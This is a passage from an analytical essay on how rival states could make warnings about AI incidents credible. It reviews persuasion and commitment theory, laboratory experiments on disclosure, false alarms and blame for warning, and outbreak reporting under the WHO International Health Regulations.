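At ρ = 1, her best report is deliberately imprecise and gives the right answer three times in four. After good news, the firm is exactly three quarters sure that the economy is good, and after bad news it is one quarter sure. It invests 2 after good news and still invests 1 after bad news, an average of 3/2.

At ρ = 2/3 the blurred report no longer works, because the leader would announce good news whenever she controlled the bank, and good news would then leave the firm less than three quarters sure that the economy is good. She therefore orders a fully accurate report. The firm then gets good news whenever the economy is good, and also in the third of bad cases where she interferes. The probability of good news is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so the firm's posterior is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or exactly three quarters. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news,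 an average of 4/3.

| ρ | The official report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | blurred | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | good news accurate, bad news blurred | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | partly blurred | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | fully accurate | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| just below 2/3 | no useful report | 1 | 1/4 |

The firm does best at ρ = 2/3. At full strength, the bank never has to say outright that the economy is bad, and the firm still invests a little after bad news. Once the firm suspects interference, the leader has to make the official good news more accurate to keep it believable. At ρ = 3/4, official good news no longer covers any bad economies, and the firm still invests a little after bad news only because bad news also covers a third of the good economies. Below that level, the leader has to report some bad economies plainly. Lipnowski and colleagues call this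 benefit to the firm "productive mistrust".

When credibility is just below 2/3, even a fully accurate report cannot make good news believable. The firm ignores the bank and makes its small investment, and the leader's average drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender benefits from commitment, such a collapse of trust occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. It seldom occurs right at full credibility, so a small doubt about an otherwise solid rule usually does little harm.

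An agency's loss of independence may therefore not be visible. If A writes its own rule in the running example, it gets a reaction from B in 40 percent of cases at every ρ from 1 down to 0.75. Ministers could interfere a little more each year without reducing how often B reacts, until one more intervention made B stop reacting.

Trust can work differently if the two sides' interests partly overlap. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a result by Min (2021) for the standard Crawford and Sobel case, where A wants B's response to exceed the severity of the accident by a fixed amount. In that case, any positive probability of commitment makes both sides strictly better off than cheap talk alone would.

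### Counting the messages

B may be able to count A's notifications even if it cannot see how A applies its rule. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender who can depart from the announced rule only in ways that don't change how often each message is sent overall. Employers would notice if a university gave everyone an A, for example, but not if it misgraded individual students.

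Whether counting helps depends on what the sender gains by swapping cases. In their used-car example, 30 percent of the cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the dealer passes every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60 percent pass. But the dealer values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so it gains by failing all the good cars and passing an equal number of bad ones, which keeps the pass rate at 60 percent. The buyer anticipates this swap, so the grades carry no information and the dealer sells no cars.

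In the companion example, a school wants to place all its students but gains more from placing an able one. Swapping grades between weak and able students would hurt the school, so the grades stay credible. Lin and Liu also show that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, whatever the facts, gains nothing from any swap. Such a sender can achieve everything full commitment would allow just by publishing its message frequencies and sticking to them.

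A sender that wants B to disconnect regardless of the facts falls into this last category, so a published quota of warnings could in principle replace the rule. But the sender would be honest only because it is indifferent between using the quota on true warnings and using it on false ones. If A is hostile enough to prefer that B waste money on false alarms and suffer real attacks, A is like the used-car dealer, and B learns nothing from its warnings. If A fears that a real agent will spread from B's networks back to its own, A is like the school, and the quota works.

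The method needs many cases, which Lin and Liu assume are available. Suppose A has a serious accident one year in ten and always hides it. An honest state with the same accident rate would still have a 35 percent chance of ten silent years, and B would have to wait 29 years before the silence became suspicious by the usual 5 percent standard. Lowering the trigger to include near misses would speed this up. With ten reportable events a year, four months of silence would already look suspicious. But A could then report all its near misses and leave out the disaster, which is a version of the dealer's swap. And if incidents are unlike one another, B may not know which ones to count together.

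### A reputation for accurate warnings

Best and Quigley (2017) start from a deterrent: "The cost of being caught lying today is being ignored tomorrow." Their example is an online seller whose only reason to describe poor goods honestly is the fear of a bad review. How far that fear can keep the seller honest depends on what later customers can see of the seller's record.

In the running example, whether A stays honest depends on how often occasions for a warning arise. Under a truthful rule, A gets a reaction in 20 percent of cases. If it sends one false alarm, it gains a reaction today, worth 1, but B finds out and never listens again. Suppose A values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. If occasions arise once a year, the lost reactions are worth 1.8 and A stays honest. If they arise every two years, the lost reactions are worth 0.85 and A lies. If they arise once a decade,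 the loss is only about 0.11. If A's government might be replaced, it would value future reactions even less.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, ask whether reputation can replace legal commitment for an institution that makes periodic public announcements. Drawing on earlier theory, they answer that it can if the institution is almost perfectly patient and its audience thinks it may be one of a wide range of institutions that each follow a fixed rule out of habit or principle. Both conditions suit a central bank better than a state that has had one AI emergency.

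The published version of Best and Quigley's paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, adds that when receivers see all past feedback, persuasion often requires punishment that lowers payoffs along the way, even if receivers can check accuracy perfectly. A record that publishes only coarse summary statistics can avoid this punishment and support anything up to the full-commitment outcome. In the running example, if the rule permits false alarms in a quarter of harmless cases, A can claim that any particular false alarm was a permitted one. B would have to distrust A for a while after each false alarm to keep A from sending one in every harmless case. Publishing only A's overall false-alarm rate makes these periods of distrust unnecessary. A truthful rule also avoids the problem, because every deliberate false alarm breaches it.

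All of this assumes that B eventually learns whether a warning was accurate, but B often will not learn this when it takes protective measures. If B disconnects its hospitals and no attack follows, the warning may have been false or the disconnection may have worked.

A concern for reputation can also distort warnings. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, motivated by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, models an agency that privately receives early information about recurring threats. Its reputation is the public's belief in the accuracy of that information. An agency with a low reputation plays down threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. One with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation declines. Only an agency with a moderate reputation reports everything it knows. A new office for AI incidents, with no record, would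 probably start with a low reputation, and the model predicts that it would then understate the danger. Because the model assumes that threats recur, it doesn't explain how such an office could build a record from one or two emergencies.

### Penalties for misreporting

A penalty could work even on the first occasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019), the sender publicly designs an investigation, sees the result in private and then reports it, at a cost that depends on the result. The paper gives conditions under which the sender reports everything truthfully. The sender's loss from being unable to commit is then the communication cost needed to sustain the beliefs it wants to create.

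The penalty needed to make A report an accident depends on the chance that B would discover a concealed one. In the earlier example, A lost 20 by reporting. If B has a one-in-four chance of discovering a concealed accident, the penalty must be at least 80 for reporting to be as good for A as concealment. If the chance is one in twenty, it must be at least 400. Unlike the incentive from reputation, this one does not weaken when accidents are rare. But no court can impose the penalty, so B would have to do it, for example through tariffs. Tariffs would also hurt B, so A may doubt that B would impose them.

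If an unfamiliar accident fits none of the agreed triggers, A can say that it broke no rule. Eilat and Neeman (2023) instead make the sender's loss depend on whether it has misled the receiver, and a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived. They also note, following Sobel, that people can lie without deceiving and deceive without lying, for example by staying silent. Without a rule, B learns little from A's silence, so the silence hardly misleads it. Once B has learned from a rule to read silence as "no accident", A deceives B by hiding one, even if A never says anything false. A penalty based on how badly B was misled would cover accidents that nobody had foreseen, although the two states would have to agree afterwards on what B had believed.

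### Messages the sender will not regret

Another approach is to write only rules that A would be willing to follow when an incident occurs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, restrict the sender to rules under which no message leaves it worse off than if it had disclosed nothing.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a credit agency wants a lender to approve loans. The lender refuses a borrower whose chance of repaying is below 0.3, makes a small loan if the chance is 0.3 or higher, and makes a huge loan if repayment is certain. The agency gets 0, 1 and 10 respectively, and half of all borrowers will repay. The agency's best rule is to reveal whether each borrower will repay, which gets it an average of 5. But following that rule gets it 0 for each bad borrower, when staying silent would have got it 1. If the agency is restricted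 to rules under which no report leaves it worse off than silence, it can certify 2 in 7 of all borrowers as sure to repay and put everyone else in a group with a 0.3 chance. Its average then falls to about 3.6. In other settings, including some models of trade between a buyer and a seller, Zhang and colleagues prove that the restriction does not lower the sender's average payoff.

The condition applies to each message separately, so it applies whether there is one emergency or a hundred. Whether it helps depends on what B does by default. If B already suspects A and has disconnected, admitting an accident leaves A no worse off, so a truthful rule meets the condition. If B trusts A and is connected, any admission that makes B react hurts A, so no useful rule meets the condition. This is the case that worries governments most, an accident that the rival does not suspect.

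The comparison is also only between sending a message and staying silent, not between different messages. A sender that wants a reaction does no worse by saying "no hazard" than by staying silent, since B would have stayed connected anyway, but it would still gain by raising a false alarm. The restriction is therefore more useful for messages that A cannot fake.

### Investigations that nobody else sees

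A state that follows its disclosure rule can still mislead its rival by investigating further and publishing only the results that suit it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that publicly commits to one investigation and reports its result. The sender can then run more investigations in private and hide any of their results, but it cannot falsify them. The receiver does not know how many more the sender can run.

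Dai and colleagues use drug trials to motivate their model. Companies must report the results of certain trials to the American drug regulator within a year. Dai and colleagues cite a count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that about 41 percent of the 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the deadline. Those companies were subject to a national law and a regulator, so compliance with a treaty between rival states could well be worse.

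In their main example, the receiver has three responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose A is the sender, B is the receiver, and the responses are doing nothing, filtering A's traffic and disconnecting. B filters when it puts the probability of a hazard between 1/3 and 2/3, and disconnects when it puts it higher. If the agreed monitoring report leaves B at one half, B filters. A then has reason to order a private forensic study, because it can publish the study if it confirms the hazard, which makes B disconnect, and hide it if it clears the agent, in which case B goes on filtering.

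But B can work this out. If there is an even chance that A could have made such a study, hearing nothing further lowers B's belief from 1/2 to 1/3, which is barely enough for filtering. If the chance is 60 percent, B's belief falls to 0.29 and it does nothing. This suspicion hurts a sender that had no further evidence. Dai and colleagues prove that the sender gets less than its full-commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about the sender's capacity and the best public investigation leaves the receiver with a belief the sender could improve on in this way.

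The problem disappears when B has only two responses. A's best rule then leaves B either certain that there is no hazard or just willing to disconnect, and A could gain nothing from further evidence in either case. The problem also disappears if B knows exactly how many investigations A can run, because A can then account for all of them. This is an argument for a notification agreement to make states register every forensic study before it begins, as medical journals require for trials. That requirement would be hard to enforce on a government with its own intelligence services.

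Arieli and Stewart (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. Their sender commits to nothing. It privately runs as many tests as it can and shows the receiver whichever result it likes. Under fairly general conditions, it can still achieve the payoff it would get with full commitment.

To apply the method to the running example, suppose that after each test there is an even chance that A can run another, so that it runs two on average. A repeats one test that always detects a real hazard and gives a false alarm 14 percent of the time, and it shows B a positive result if it ever gets one. If B took that result at face value, it would believe there was a hazard with probability 0.64. But B knows that A can keep testing and choose which result to show, which raises the overall false-alarm rate to 25 percent. B's belief is therefore exactly 0.5, and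 it disconnects. The stricter test makes up for A's lack of commitment, but B is no better off, since its expected loss is still 0.10, as under A's best binding rule.

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver may believe anything after seeing unexpected evidence, and may even doubt a conclusive proof. If the receiver must instead rule out whatever that evidence disproves, the result needs a further condition. Arieli and Stewart show that, for a sender that cares only about the receiver's action, this condition is equivalent to the one in Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's paper, that the sender cannot gain by revealing more.

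None of this relies on repeated emergencies, so it would apply to the first one. But it does require that A cannot forge evidence and can always run at least one test. Arieli and Stewart show that, for the result to hold, the chance that the sender has no test to run must not exceed the smallest probability, across all states of the world, that its best rule leads to the response it likes least. In the running example, A's best rule never leaves B connected when the hazard is real, so that smallest probability is zero. A therefore falls short of its full-commitment payoff if B thinks there is any chance that A has no test to run. A government that has just learned that an agent is loose on foreign servers may well have no logs and no copy of the agent's code.

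## Laboratory experiments on commitment, silence and false alarms

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix ρ exactly, tell both players what it is and have a computer enforce it. Fréchette and colleagues tested their own model this way with 384 New York University undergraduates.

### The urn game

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns 2 dollars for guessing its colour. The sender earns 2 dollars whenever the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's actual colour, so the sender resembles a state that wants its rival to react to every warning, true or false. The receiver's prior for red is one third, below the threshold of one half for guessing red, so a receiver who learns nothing should guess blue.

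Each round has three stages. In the commitment stage, the sender moves sliders that set how often each colour of ball will produce the message "red", "blue" or a blank, and the receiver sees these settings. In the revision stage, the sender learns the colour of the ball drawn and can secretly change the settings for it. In the guessing stage, the receiver guesses the ball's colour for every message that could arrive. The secret settings decide the message with probability 1 − ρ and the original settings with probability ρ, as in the example of the minister's telephone call.

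Fréchette and colleagues ran six versions of the game, with ρ set at 20, 80 or 100 percent and no revision stage at 100. In half of them the sender could send any message about any ball, while in the rest the software blocked false colours, so a sender could hide a red ball behind a blank message but could not call it blue. Each student played one version in one role for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly drawn partner each time and full feedback after every round. The 24 sessions lasted about 100 minutes each, and students earned $36.55 on average, including $10 for turning up. The analysis uses only the last ten rounds, to give the students time to learn the game.

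Fréchette and colleagues measured how much the senders revealed by calculating the guesses that a perfect reasoner would make from the messages, then correlating those guesses with the true colours. The correlation is 1 if the messages always reveal the colour and 0 if they never change the best guess. Using a perfect reasoner's guesses keeps the receivers' mistakes out of the measure.

| Messages | ρ | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
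| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can be false | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Can be false | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Can be false | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Cannot be false | 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cannot be false | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Cannot be false | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The predictions follow from the model's two thresholds for ρ, which in this game are one half when messages can be false and two thirds when they cannot. At full commitment, the sender should call every red ball and half of the blue ones red, which leaves the receiver just willing to guess red.

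As predicted, more commitment (a higher ρ) made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative. For unverifiable messages, all of the gain came from raising commitment from 20 to 80 percent, and the small difference between 80 and 100 percent was not statistically significant. It is encouraging for states that can promise only partial compliance that an 80 percent rule did about as well as a perfect one. But the ball was red one time in three, and a rarer hazard would need a more reliable rule.

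### Receivers discount a rule that senders can override

Receivers took ρ into account. Fréchette and colleagues calculated how likely red was after each "red" message, assuming the published settings had produced it. At full commitment, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the settings made red the likelier colour than when they did not. At a ρ of 20 percent, the difference was only 6 points. For blank messages in the versions without false messages, the differences were 56 and 14 points. This is direct evidence that people believe the same warning more when the sender is bound to the rule behind it.

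Receivers had good reason to be wary. At a ρ of 80 percent with unverifiable messages, the senders' published settings alone would have given a correlation of 0.43, and their secret revisions alone a correlation of 0.02. Senders promised to report many of the blue balls as blue, but after seeing a blue ball they tended to switch to "red". Like the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, they gave in to the temptation to break a promise, and they did so within a single round.

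When ρ was 20 percent, the sender could override the published settings four times in five, yet those settings were at least as informative, with a correlation of 0.48. So an honest-looking rule was a poor guide to whether the sender would follow it. If the same holds between states, B would learn little from the text of A's disclosure rule and would have to judge ρ from how A carries it out.

When messages could not be false, senders revised in the opposite direction. The correlation was 0.83 under the published settings and 0.99 under the secret ones. Senders planned to send a blank message for some red balls, but when they saw a red ball, they disclosed it.

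### Commitment blindness

In theory, verifiable and unverifiable messages should reveal the same amount of information at full commitment, with a correlation of 0.50 for both. Fréchette and colleagues instead observed 0.77 for verifiable messages and 0.34 for unverifiable ones. They call this difference the information gap and attribute most of it to "commitment blindness", where a sender who can commit behaves like one who cannot.

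A commitment-blind sender with unverifiable messages says "red" about every ball, both in the published settings and in the revision, so the messages convey nothing. A commitment-blind sender with verifiable messages shows every red ball and sends a blank for every blue one, so the receiver can always work out the colour. This mistake therefore lowers the correlation when messages are unverifiable and raises it when they are verifiable.

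Fréchette and colleagues looked for such senders in the versions with a ρ of 80 percent, where they could compare a student's public and private choices. A clustering algorithm sorted the strategies into four groups. With unverifiable messages, 46 percent of strategies responded to commitment roughly as theory predicts, and 30 percent were commitment blind. Another 9 percent seemed to reflect a mild reluctance to lie, and the rest fitted no pattern. With verifiable messages, 33 percent were commitment blind. A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 percent of the time, which suggests a lasting misunderstanding rather than random error.

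Other explanations fit less well. A reluctance to lie would make unverifiable messages more informative than theory predicts, not less. Receivers' mistakes explain only about a third of the gap. A sender who responded optimally to the students' actual guesses would have reached correlations of 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 with unverifiable ones. A statistical model that allowed for noisy choices and different types of sender reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap.

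The 0.60 corresponds to false alarms for about 37 percent of blue balls, while the theoretical optimum is 50 percent. Some receivers did not act as soon as red became as likely as blue, so a sender did better by leaving a margin above that point, just as A did when it was unsure of B's action threshold.

Fréchette and colleagues do not know why some students were commitment blind. The students may have misunderstood what commitment meant, formed wrong beliefs about receivers, or copied in the commitment stage what they planned to do in the revision stage. The commitment stage is also harder, since the sender has to plan for balls that the computer has not yet drawn. An extra version of the game provides some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, raised the receiver's action threshold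 from one half to three quarters while keeping the sender's task about as complex. Theory predicts that the sender will then be more honest, calling one blue ball in six red instead of one in two, and the results supported this prediction.

The size of the shortfall for unverifiable messages also depends on the measure. The correlation doesn't reflect messages that change the receiver's belief without taking it past one half, so Fréchette and colleagues also compared the average posterior for red balls with the average for blue ones. With unverifiable messages at full commitment, this difference was 0.30, slightly above the predicted 0.25. With verifiable messages it was 0.69, against the same prediction. The finding that verifiable messages inform more than theory predicts is therefore more secure than the finding that unverifiable messages inform less.

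This is a reason for a notification agreement to require evidence, such as logs or samples of an agent's code, even when a rule already binds the sender. Fréchette and colleagues similarly conclude that their results give a new reason to make misreporting harder. As in the model, though, the senders always knew the colour and could always prove it, which a state may be unable to do.

### Other tests of persuasion

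Fréchette and colleagues summarise several other experiments that let senders commit to a disclosure rule. In Nguyen (2017), senders chose from a short menu of ready-made rules. A large fraction chose the rule that was best given how receivers behaved, which revealed part of the truth. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) compared persuasion by information with persuasion by payment. Senders kept more of the gains when they used information, and on average they played close to the theoretical optimum. However, the design built some of the optimal behaviour into the task, so it could not fully test whether people would find the optimum themselves.

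Au and Li (2018) let senders choose the receiver's posterior beliefs directly, so receivers did not have to do Bayesian calculations. They also added reciprocity to the theory, meaning that people reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, and their results departed from the standard theory. Reciprocity could matter a great deal for the rule with 25 percent false alarms, because that rule leaves B no better off and even slight resentment could lead B to ignore A's warnings. A would then have a practical reason to share the gain by accepting a stricter trigger with fewer false alarms.

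In another experiment, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) found that senders with full commitment deliberately obscured evidence that they could not falsify. This fits the finding that students published settings that hid some of the red balls. A duty to produce evidence would probably also need a standard for clarity, because A could otherwise send B a million lines of raw logs.

### Students in place of governments

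The students were strangers who could win or lose 2 dollars a round. The result most likely to carry over to governments is that receivers discount messages from a rule that the sender can override. Intelligence analysts can see this problem too, since undergraduates saw it within an hour and a half. Foreign ministries also have more time, more staff and a stronger motive to check whether a message came from the rule or from the sender.

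The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The experimenter told the students ρ, but B would have to estimate it for a rival, perhaps from no past cases. A suspicious B might put it below the threshold however sincere A was. The students also had many rounds of practice with full feedback, which no pair of states will get with serious AI accidents.

Fréchette and colleagues matched participants at random to imitate a single encounter, which removed any chance to build a reputation or take revenge. They point to experiments on competing firms in which fixed pairs learned to collude and randomly matched pairs did not. The United States and China are a fixed pair, so they could sustain honest warnings over many routine incidents, but they also have old grievances that strangers in a laboratory do not.

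Commitment blindness could be rarer in governments, which can hire game theorists, but it could also survive there in another form. A minister who treats every message to a rival as bargaining might draft a disclosure rule as a bargaining tool too, and so lose the credibility the rule was supposed to provide.

The computer also enforced the rule, so no student could renounce it, redefine a red ball or delay the message for a week, as a state could.

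### Too much trust in talk and in silence

Discretionary warnings do better in the laboratory than in theory. In the research that Fréchette and colleagues review, senders of unverifiable messages usually reveal more than theory predicts, and receivers believe them more than they should. Cai and Wang (2006) found both. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) let traders talk before a deal in a market where theory predicts no trade, even if they talk. Talking increased trade, partly because listeners were too credulous. Dickhaut and colleagues (1995) confirmed Crawford and Sobel's central prediction that people share more information when their interests are closer.

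These results weaken the claim that only a binding rule can get a warning taken seriously. They do not show that B would be right to trust a warning, because senders in these experiments could exploit credulous receivers. Governments that regard each other as adversaries probably start from much less trust than students do, so the theoretical prediction that warnings are ignored may be more accurate for them.

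People also misread silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback.

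The unravelling argument then fails at its first step. In the earlier example of an agent that has entered up to 100 machines, a fully trusting B would take silence to mean the average, 50. A would then disclose any figure below 50 and hide any figure above it, so the true average when A stayed silent would be 75. B would prepare for an incident two thirds as large as it should expect, and A would have no reason to disclose more.

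Feedback seems to teach people to distrust silence. Fréchette and colleagues gave their students full feedback after every round and found no special bias in how receivers treated a blank. Jin and colleagues found a lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. States are closer to the second case, because B may learn years later, or never, that A had an accident in a month when it reported nothing. But experience does not always solve the problem outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grades as evidence that sellers with poor results stay silent in real markets too.

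Like the trusted state discussed earlier, a sender whose silence reassures B has little reason to accept a disclosure rule. B has more reason to ask for one but may not see the need, because it misjudges silence.

### False alarms and how to word a warning

Even an honest warning system raises false alarms, and people who have heard several tend to ignore the next one, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested whether the form of a warning changes this effect. In each of 100 rounds, students at two American public universities chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the other half. All knew that the loss would occur in 50 percent of rounds on average.

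The probability of a loss changed from round to round. Some students saw the current probability, some saw a recommendation to pay or to take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither. Combined with the two costs, this made eight groups of 30 students. The recommended choice was always the one that would earn the most on average. Students received one dollar for every 1,000 tokens they won and earned 17 dollars on average, including 5 for turning up.

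The students with the high cost faced a decision like that of a country considering whether to disconnect its hospitals. Without a forecast, their best choice was to take the risk, which Bolton and Katok call the status quo action, because an average 50 percent chance of losing 100 did not justify paying 75 to avoid it. When the forecast was above 75 percent, their best choice was to pay, the "siren action." Even a perfectly calculated recommendation to pay could therefore be a false alarm up to one time in four.

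Recommendations were better at keeping students on the status quo action when it was right, while stated probabilities were better at getting them to take the siren action. Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to the false certainty of recommendations. A plain instruction to pay looks like a mistake when no loss follows, whereas a forecast of 80 percent allows for a harmless outcome. Students trusted later instructions less after such apparent mistakes. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up study with the high cost, Bolton and Katok told students how the recommendations were worked out, but found little evidence that this could replace the probabilities.

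A state that warns another is recommending that it protect itself, so a rule should probably require the sender to state how likely it thinks the danger is. The invented rule for the runaway agent does not require this. A recommendation also assumes that the sender knows how much the receiver would lose by protecting itself. The experimenters knew this exactly, but A does not know how much harm a week without hospital networks would do to B. B therefore needs a probability from A to apply its own threshold for acting.

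The students had no reason to suspect the forecaster, who gained nothing from their choices. A rival could inflate the figure, and one harmless outcome would not disprove a claimed 80 percent. With many warnings, B could check whether about eight in ten such claims came true, but two or three warnings would be too few. The students also saw whether a loss would have occurred even when they had paid to avoid it, whereas a country that disconnects its networks often cannot tell whether doing so prevented a loss.

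### The official who has to send the warning

The models treat A as a single decision-maker, but somebody in A has to speak up first. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending 10 billion dollars on a vaccine. Half would have to warn under their own names, and the other half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

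People were more reluctant to warn of unlikely risks than likely ones, even when the expected harm was about the same. Participants in another study imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity with either storm. That comparison rests on two samples, and Caviola and colleagues want more research before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that American and Chinese officials may not be equally ready to use a shared warning channel.

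Two of the samples more closely resembled the people who would handle an AI accident. The 498 elected local policymakers in the United States preferred anonymity more strongly for an unlikely large loss of revenue than for a likely small one. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI. The researchers worried more about criticism over an unlikely severe risk (average 3.56) than over a likely moderate one (2.96), although both risks were equally important to prepare for.

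The fear of blame is realistic. People judged a decision to warn less justified when the danger did not occur, even if the evidence at the time had supported the warning, and a sample of judges and lawyers made the same error. Participants were also much more willing to warn if others already had, which leaves the greatest burden on whoever notices the accident first.

The main remedy that Caviola and colleagues tested is anonymity. A government cannot notify a rival anonymously, but an engineer or a duty officer inside A could report anonymously to the agency that sends the notification. Another remedy is to say how likely the risk is. When nothing happened, people blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warning had included this, which agrees with Bolton and Katok's result from the receiver's side.

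Caviola and colleagues also propose that institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, so that experts who give warnings are answering a question. They have not tested this. A precommitted rule could protect officials in a similar way. If a rule required notification whenever an AI agent had run for an hour beyond its developer's control, an officer who sent the notification would be following orders and would not be making a personal prediction. The protection would be weak if the trigger were vague, because the officer would have to judge whether the event qualified and could be blamed for judging wrongly.

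All of these answers concern imagined situations, and the differences are modest, at 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the virus study. But people who report real dangers for a living describe similar pressures. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* surveyed field epidemiologists, of whom 42.9 percent said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on outbreak notifications, and 39.3 percent said the same of pressure not to report. Lower-level officials may fear retaliation for drawing attention to an outbreak or blame for having failed to prevent it, and local officials may hold back a report when they think they can control the outbreak themselves. The survey is small, since the 42.9 percent represents 24 people, and it measures what epidemiologists believe about the obstacles, not how many reports those obstacles stopped.

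## Disease outbreaks: notification under the International Health Regulations

Unlike the rule in the urn game, which a computer enforced, the International Health Regulations have no enforcer. Under this agreement, governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The Regulations bind 196 countries, by the count in WHO's *International Health Regulations*, and the current trigger for reporting took effect in June 2007 for rivals and allies alike. No other agreement offers as much evidence on how governments behave when they have accepted a reporting trigger in advance.

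An older version of the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments that feared for their trade often failed to report even those. WHO's members began to revise it in 1995. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, traces the revision to uneven compliance during outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. The old rules also did not cover SARS, a new lung disease that reached 29 countries. China reported 300 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to mid-November, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The revised Regulations of 2005 require a state to notify WHO of any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern".

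### The test in Annex 2

Annex 2 of the Regulations sets out how a government decides whether an event meets that description. The current version, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sorts events into three groups.

| What a country detects | What it must do |
| --- | --- |
| A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS | Notify WHO |
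| An event involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, or a disease of special regional concern | Answer the four questions |
| Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

Under Annex 2, a state must answer four questions about an event: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are "yes", the state must notify. Otherwise it need not notify yet, but it must reassess the event when it learns more. The fourth question makes the risk of trade restrictions count towards the duty to report, even though the prospect of losing trade is a government's best reason to keep quiet.

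The state has 24 hours to notify, counted from when it has assessed the event, not from when the first patient falls ill. Under a separate annex, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the two periods together allow about three days after the news reaches the capital. The notification must describe any health measures the state has taken, and the state must then keep sending the information it has on cases, deaths and laboratory results.

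Each country designates a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends these messages but does not necessarily decide what to send. Under the UK government's protocol, when a laboratory confirms a case of a listed disease, the focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry and notifies WHO within 24 hours of the confirmation. For any other event, it first assesses the likely international impact with disease experts. So in the UK, even a confirmed smallpox case goes to a ministry before WHO is notified, much like the minister with the telephone in the model of partial commitment.

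Suppose that on Monday morning a provincial hospital tells the capital about a pneumonia that resembles SARS and has killed several of its nurses. No laboratory has identified the cause, so the list of four diseases does not apply. Annex 2 gives cases among health staff as an example of high impact, so the event counts as serious. An unexplained pneumonia that kills nurses is also unusual. Two yes answers are enough to require the state to notify, although nobody yet knows whether the disease can spread abroad. Officials have until Wednesday morning to finish their assessment and until Thursday morning to send the message. If the laboratory finds on Tuesday that the disease is SARS, the state must notify on the basis of one confirmed case, whatever the answers to the questions.

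The list commits a government more firmly than the questions do. Anyone who later learns that a government hid a case of polio can see that it broke the rule. But a government that hides the pneumonia can say that it judged the deaths to be within the normal range and the risk of spread to be small. It can say this because it assesses events on its own territory, and Annex 2 illustrates words such as "serious" and "significant" but sets no threshold for them.

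### Reports from other sources

According to the Transparency Policy Project, the first information about the SARS outbreak in China came from millions of phone and internet messages in Guangdong province and from private services such as ProMED-mail, on which experts circulate news of outbreaks. These reports led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak.

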